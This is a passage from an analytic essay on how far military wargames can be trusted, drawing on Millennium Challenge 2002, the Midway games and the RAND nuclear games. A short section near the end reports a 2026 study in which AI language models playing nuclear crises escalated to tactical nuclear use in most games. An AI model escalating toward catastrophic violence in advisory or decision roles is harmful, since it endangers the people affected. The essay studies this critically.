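| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
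| Investment in steel plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| One employee's pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria over river water, 1975 | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' strike | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

A later experiment separated thinking about a role from acting it out. For *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong asked 27 naval postgraduate students and 103 less experienced students to predict the decisions made in nine conflicts by imagining themselves in each party's position. The naval students were right 31 percent of the time and the others 33 percent, compared with 28 percent for guessing. Novices who acted out the roles with each other were right 60 percent of the time. So Downes-Martin has good reason to distrust people's predictions of decisions in a conflict, but McGrady is right that interaction can produce something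 better than a prediction.

These results also make expertise look less important than the 2009 talk suggested. Green recruited two groups of experienced negotiators, managers and mediators for the nurses' strike. Neither group reached an agreement in an hour and a half, though both then picked the real agreement from the list. Two groups are too few to show whether experts play more realistically than students.

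These disputes were very different from the supply game. Most were negotiations that ended in one choice from a short list, and only the quarrel between Iraq and Syria involved states close to war. The parties also settled the outcome among themselves, with nobody ruling on whether a submarine sank a ship or a government panicked, so Green's results don't address the criticism of umpires. They also give little reassurance to a sponsor who pays for one game, because nearly four in ten single role-plays gave the wrong answer. When Green combined the role-plays of each dispute, he got the right answer for seven of the eight, which supports Downes-Martin's advice to play games repeatedly.

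John Hanley gives a military example in the 2017 report by Downes-Martin and colleagues, a US Navy game from February 1990 about an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, and Hanley writes that the game had accurately anticipated what would drive the Soviet response. His other examples are also successes, so they can't show how often games get such things wrong.

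### Two nuclear games at RAND

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, a research organization funded by the US Air Force, built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". John Emery describes them in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021). In the mathematicians' version, which greatly simplified world politics, players used nuclear weapons several times. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union began with hydrogen bombs, and a third player representing the Middle East then occupied them. The social scientists' version was more realistic and allowed freer play, and nobody ever used a nuclear weapon in it.

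W. P. Davison recalled that players in the social scientists' game felt a "sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for "bold, imaginative policies" in the classroom or in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticized. His account fits McGrady's argument, because having to act changed what people chose. It also fits Downes-Martin's, because the players' stated opinions had been a poor guide to their decisions.

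Neither game shows what a real president would have done. Emery attributes the difference to realism, which engaged the players' emotions in one game but not the other. That is plausible, but the rules and the players also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. RAND would have learned more by having the same people play both games. A sponsor who saw only the mathematicians' results could easily have concluded that leaders would be quick to use the bomb, when the players may have been responding to the mathematicians' simplifications.

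## False lessons, groupthink and games quoted as proof

If Blue wins the supply game, the admiral will probably want to tell the rest of the navy that the plan works. In his 2009 talk, Downes-Martin argued that a wargame can give evidence against a plan but never for it, because the game follows one path through an enormous number of possible decisions.

### One path among thousands

A game of ten moves with three options each has 3^10, or 59,049, possible paths, and a single play follows one of them. If a plan is supposed to work whatever the enemy does, one defeat shows that it doesn't, but one victory can't show that it does because 59,048 paths remain unexplored. Downes-Martin therefore wanted games to compare the disadvantages of the alternatives, against a Red cell with the best possible chance of winning, since sponsors can easily list the advantages of their own proposals. The admiral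 would then learn what stops each option, whether twelve small ships or three large ones.

But hardly anyone expects a plan to work on every path. The admiral wants to know whether it will usually work, and a win can be evidence that it will. Suppose, for illustration, that Blue wins 80 percent of games when a plan is good and 40 percent when it is bad, and that the admiral starts out thinking a plan is equally likely to be good or bad. If Blue played 100 good plans and 100 bad ones once each, it would win 80 games with the good plans and 40 with the bad ones. The chance that a plan is good is therefore 80 in 120, or 67 percent, after a win and 20 in 80, or 25 percent, after a loss.

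If somebody has rigged the game so that Blue always wins, the win tells the admiral nothing, and the chance stays at 50 percent. The admiral may also be unsure, and think it equally likely that the game was rigged or fair:

| The admiral's view of the game | Chance that the plan is good after a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly fair | 67% | 25% |
| As likely rigged as fair | 56% | 25% |
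| Certainly rigged for Blue | 50% | Blue can't lose |

Suspicion that a game was rigged weakens a win as evidence but not a loss, because only a fair game could have produced a loss. This is a better reason for treating the two differently than the one Downes-Martin gave, since people with a stake in a plan have far more reason to arrange a victory than a defeat. "Never" is still too strong, because a win is evidence to the extent that Blue had a real chance of losing.

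A loss counts against the plan only if the game's assumptions hold. The model that gave Blue's aircraft 25 percent effectiveness at night could have made a good air plan fail. A loss also gives little guidance on what to do instead. According to Halldale's *Gaming the Wargames* (2021), General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that losses to simulated Chinese forces had led to "expanded maneuver", a concept that spreads ships, aircraft and troops over a wider area. The losses were a reason to doubt the old way of fighting, but expanded maneuver needed its own tests.

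The naval wargamer John Hanley thinks that describing a game as a single path understates its value. In his paper for Downes-Martin and colleagues, he points out that players discuss their options at every move, so they consider many branches while playing only one. They do, but Red never gets to respond to an option that Blue only discussed. Hanley agrees that one play can't predict the outcome of a war, any more than one baseball game can predict the score of the next. He recommends playing repeatedly and drawing the results as a tree of choices and consequences. In the illustration above, if three separate groups of players each won a fair game, the chance that the plan is good would rise to 89 percent.

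Rubel was more pessimistic about combining results from different games. He objected that games not designed as repeats differ too much to compare, and that players do things they wouldn't do in a real conflict. In *Wargames & the Scientific Method*, Murphy (2017) replied that the same objections would rule out much of social science, where researchers compare cases from different times and places and run artificial experiments. Murphy, an Air Force officer with a doctorate in mathematics, argued that testing a hypothesis provides evidence, not proof. He added that scientists don't abandon a theory because of one anomaly, which is also a good reason not to scrap a plan after one defeat.

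Murphy is right that evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. But researchers who compare historical cases know that the outcomes really happened, while umpires make up part of a game's outcome. Several groups playing the supply game could therefore test whether commanders hold ships back when nobody has authority to order a beach landing, but not whether the ships would survive.

### How people learn the wrong thing

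Players remember what happened to them in a game, even if it happened only because of a dubious rule. In his paper for Downes-Martin and colleagues, Peter Perla writes that this artificial experience affects people's beliefs most when they have little real experience to compare it with. He says this is why the common phrase "We proved that in the wargame" is dangerous. Ruzic (2026) similarly argues in *The wargaming signalling paradox* that the more closely a game fits a particular scenario, the more absorbing it feels and the harder it is to notice that its assumptions about human behavior are fragile.

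Neither author offers an experiment that measures this effect. The benefits of wargaming are poorly measured too. Halldale quotes two analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, Yuna Huh Wong and Garrett Heath, who found little or no empirical research showing that wargaming promotes learning, creative thinking or problem solving. Without such research, nobody can say how often players learn sound lessons and how often they learn false ones.

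Weak opposition is a more visible source of error. In *Wargames*, Haffa and Patton (2001) described the large games that the US Army, Navy and Air Force ran about future wars. Both men had played on the Blue and Red sides, and they reported that Blue generally won. Each service used its own projected forces and often assumed that the other services had advanced less. Some games gave Blue radar satellites with almost perfect coverage, ignoring the gaps between passes and the time needed to recharge batteries. A player could easily conclude from such a game that surveillance should move to space, even though most of the case for doing so came from the designers' assumptions.

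Computers can make these assumptions harder to question. Haffa and Patton called the problem "Garbage in, Gospel out". In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) explain how this happens at the Naval War College, where all three design or analyze games. Players can ask an umpire why a carrier survived a missile salvo and argue with the ruling, but they often accept the same result when a model produces it. Players may also learn to beat the program instead of the enemy, and commanders may then change real war plans to defeat the simulated opponent.

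Haffa and Patton thought a lesson deserved more trust when different services reached it in separate games. For example, all three services' games suggested that an enemy's missiles and air defenses would keep most forces away at first, and that stealthy aircraft and submarines would have to open the way. Such agreement is useful as long as the games didn't share a mistake. Perla, discussing repeated games about a war over the Baltic states, says that analysts must first find out why the results agree and whether the reasons exist outside the game.

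### Agreement inside the room

Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to value agreement over realistically weighing the alternatives. Thomas Nagle, a retired Army strategist, applied the idea to games in War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames*. Staffs in a hierarchy usually settle their differences before they advise a commander, so the commander never hears the objections. Nagle argues that a leader learns more from several biased advisers than from one if their biases differ, they argue in front of the leader, and they return to the disputed points later.

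He wants games to work the same way. Sponsors should invite people from other services and agencies, and the control cell should record every dispute the players don't resolve. He also recommends a formal objection phase, borrowed from "matrix" games, in which players argue about whether each proposed action would succeed. In the supply game, a logistics officer who doubts the beach landing would then have to say so, and the doubt would go into the record even if the rest of Blue disagreed.

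The advice is sensible and easy to follow, but Nagle bases it on an economic model and studies of presidential decisions, not on comparisons between games. He also created an online gaming platform that uses these principles. His main example is a six-week online game for 60 players run by UK Fight Club, and the evidence that the game succeeded is the sponsor's opinion.

Downes-Martin has written less about groupthink. The report he wrote with colleagues cites research against brainstorming to explain why the group sorted its ideas in silence. The group also limited each team to eight people because extra people added time but not ideas. Both choices concern how wargamers run their own meetings. But the wish to please superiors, which he criticized in 2009, can also lead members of a cell to agree openly when they privately disagree.

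Doubts that remain at the end of a game can still be forgotten afterward. The same working group noted that people rarely read the full report and prefer the "hot wash", the discussion held immediately after play, which the group called analytically invalid. Bill Simpson, a member, added that a final report can take months, and by then people have lost interest. He suggested a series of increasingly detailed reports, starting with a single page. That would help only if the page included the main assumptions, because the admiral's colleagues may not see any of the later reports.

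Publishing a result can also make it hard to take back. Ruzic argues that governments that publish confident military plans tie their leaders' reputations to those plans, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's plans for 2027. This is plausible, but the examples are weak evidence about wargames. He infers what Russia's games assumed from how the invasion went, and his main Chinese document is a five-year plan.

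### Japan's games before Midway

The most famous cautionary tale in wargaming is about the games that Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki ran for Japanese officers aboard the battleship *Yamato* from May 1 to 4, 1942, a month before the Battle of Midway. In the usual story, American bombers attacked the Japanese carriers, and an umpire rolled dice that gave nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*, and the *Kaga* returned in a later game about New Caledonia and Fiji. In the real battle, American aircraft destroyed both carriers.

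Hanson (2016), in *Improving Operational Wargaming*, examined the episode using the CNA list of pathologies and concluded that a genuine test of the plan seemed to have been impossible. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* states that the officer playing the American side "did exactly what [US Admiral] Nimitz did".

The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), by the curator Rob Doane, gives reasons to doubt the story of the overruled dice. No records of the game survive, and the story depends on one witness, the pilot Mitsuo Fuchida. Fuchida published his account in 1951, in a book that blamed the Japanese high command for the defeat. He was wrong about other matters, including how close the Japanese carriers were to launching their own strike when the American dive bombers arrived.

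Even if Fuchida told the truth about the dice, Ugaki may have been right. The bombers in the game flew from the island of Midway. In the real battle, B-17s from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the Japanese carriers from high altitude, and all of them missed because the ships were fast and turned to avoid them. Dive bombers from the American carriers did the damage. Doane concludes that Ugaki's ruling was sound, given what level bombing could do at the time.

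So the loss in the game was poor evidence that this particular attack would work. But the Americans might still strike first by some other means, and reducing the number of hits left that possibility untested. A careful umpire would have changed the result, written down why, and tried the attack again with dive bombers. Fuchida recalled that Ugaki often set rulings aside and that every operation went smoothly, which suggests that nobody did this, but the records are missing, so we have only his word for it. People who retell the story without mentioning the type of bomber are also spreading a false lesson, because they make the dice roll look like a prediction.

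### Millennium Challenge 2002

The evidence is much better for Millennium Challenge 2002. US Joint Forces Command ran the $250 million event to test "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning wars quickly. According to Halldale, the event involved 13,500 service members, 17 locations and nine sites with live forces. Because real troops took part, it was partly an exercise rather than purely a wargame as Perla defines the term.

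Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red, a much weaker Middle Eastern state. He expected Blue to strike first, so he attacked before it could, using low-flying aircraft and speedboats packed with explosives. Red sank 19 ships in about ten minutes. The organizers refloated the fleet and started again with restrictions on Red. It could not fire on aircraft bringing in Blue's troops, had to place its air defenses in the open, and lost its chemical weapons. Hanson, citing Micah Zenko's book *Red Team*, reports that the umpires also bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to his chief of staff.

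Van Riper stepped down as Red commander and wrote a 21-page critique, which the Pentagon classified. He later called the event "a sham intended to prove what they wanted to prove". The organizers replied that he had exceeded his role, and senior officials continued to deny any undue influence. But in its official report, released a decade later, the command admitted "significant limitations and artificialities", as Halldale notes.

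There was a good reason to refloat the ships, since Congress had required a live landing against opposition and thousands of troops were waiting to practice it. Hanson writes that the umpires had to restart to meet the remaining training objectives. He accepts that umpires may change an outcome to serve another legitimate purpose or correct a gross error, as long as they record what they changed and why. He thinks that failing to record the lessons often does more harm than the change itself.

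The restrictions on Red are harder to defend. They let the troops practice, but they also removed most of Blue's chance of losing, so the Pentagon could learn almost nothing from the second attempt about whether the concept worked. This resembles the rigged game in the table. The organizers could have run the landing as a separate exercise and reported the concept as untested or defeated.

The first attempt was more informative, though it didn't prove that a real fleet would sink in ten minutes, because the result depended on how the simulation treated the speedboats and the ships' defenses. The Blue commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, sensibly treated the loss as a reason to look harder for weaknesses, and one game is enough to justify that. According to War on the Rocks, he took several tactical lessons from the defeat and later set up more than 20 "red teams", groups that look for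 weaknesses in their own side's plans.

### When the players are AI models

In 2026, commentators drew opposite lessons from the same set of wargames. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading AI language models play nuclear crises against each other in 21 match-ups. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes two popular interpretations. Some commentators took the games as proof that AI would make military decisions more dangerous. Others concluded that AI could transform wargaming by exploring strategies cheaply and automatically.

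Panda and Reddie reject both. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgment, so games between models provide data about models. They suspect that the models escalate partly because public writing on nuclear strategy contains many threats and little about backing down or accepting defeat, but they admit such explanations are uncertain. Payne's results are a good reason to test any model a military wants to use for advice in a crisis. The results can't show what a model would do with different instructions and human supervision, and they are even weaker evidence of what a president would do.

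### Checking a game against the world

In his paper for Downes-Martin and colleagues, Perla offers defenders of wargaming a standard based mainly on the product, meaning whether an insight leads to actions or predictions that turn out to be right. Most critics instead examine the process, including the rules, the models and the logic that connects a decision to its result. "Games do not predict—people do," Perla writes, and a player may get a good idea from a bad game, just as a scientist may get one by a leap that no logic justifies.

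This fairly describes where ideas come from, but it doesn't help an admiral who has to choose ships before the war. Events confirm the insight too late for the admiral to use it, and they would also confirm a lucky guess. John Curry, a historian of wargaming, made a more modest claim in a 2020 *Simulation & Gaming* article whose title calls professional wargaming "a flawed but useful tool".

Defenders' favorite success story also needs qualifying. Compton and colleagues quote Admiral Chester Nimitz, who told the Naval War College after the Second World War that its games had prepared the navy so well that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise" except kamikaze attacks. Hanley, who admires those games, writes that they also failed to predict developments in torpedoes and radar. Nimitz credited games that many people had played in many different ways, so his praise doesn't support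 relying on a single expensive event.

Perla's own solution, in *The Art of Wargaming*, is a "cycle of research" that uses games, mathematical analysis and exercises with real forces, each for what it does well. Each supplies questions or data for the next. If landing cargo over a beach looks promising in the supply game, analysts can calculate how many tons a day the beach could take. A crew can then try to unload one real ship at night, and the umpires can use the measured rate in the next game.

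An example from Haffa and Patton shows why the later steps matter. The Army's games about future wars revealed that its proposed vehicles had no practical way to store enough energy for the time they were meant to run without refueling. Haffa and Patton thought carbon nanotubes might solve this by storing huge amounts of hydrogen. Laboratories later failed to reproduce the most spectacular early claims about hydrogen storage in such materials. The games had revealed a real problem, but only physical experiments could establish whether the solution would work.

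Exercises can mislead too. Hanley cites comparisons by Wayne Hughes of the Naval Postgraduate School in which results from structured exercises differed from combat results by factors of three, five, seven or more. A crew that unloads 300 tons in a peaceful night might unload 100 under fire, or fewer than 50. The umpires should therefore run the next supply game with several unloading rates, and the admiral should ask which rates make the plan fail.
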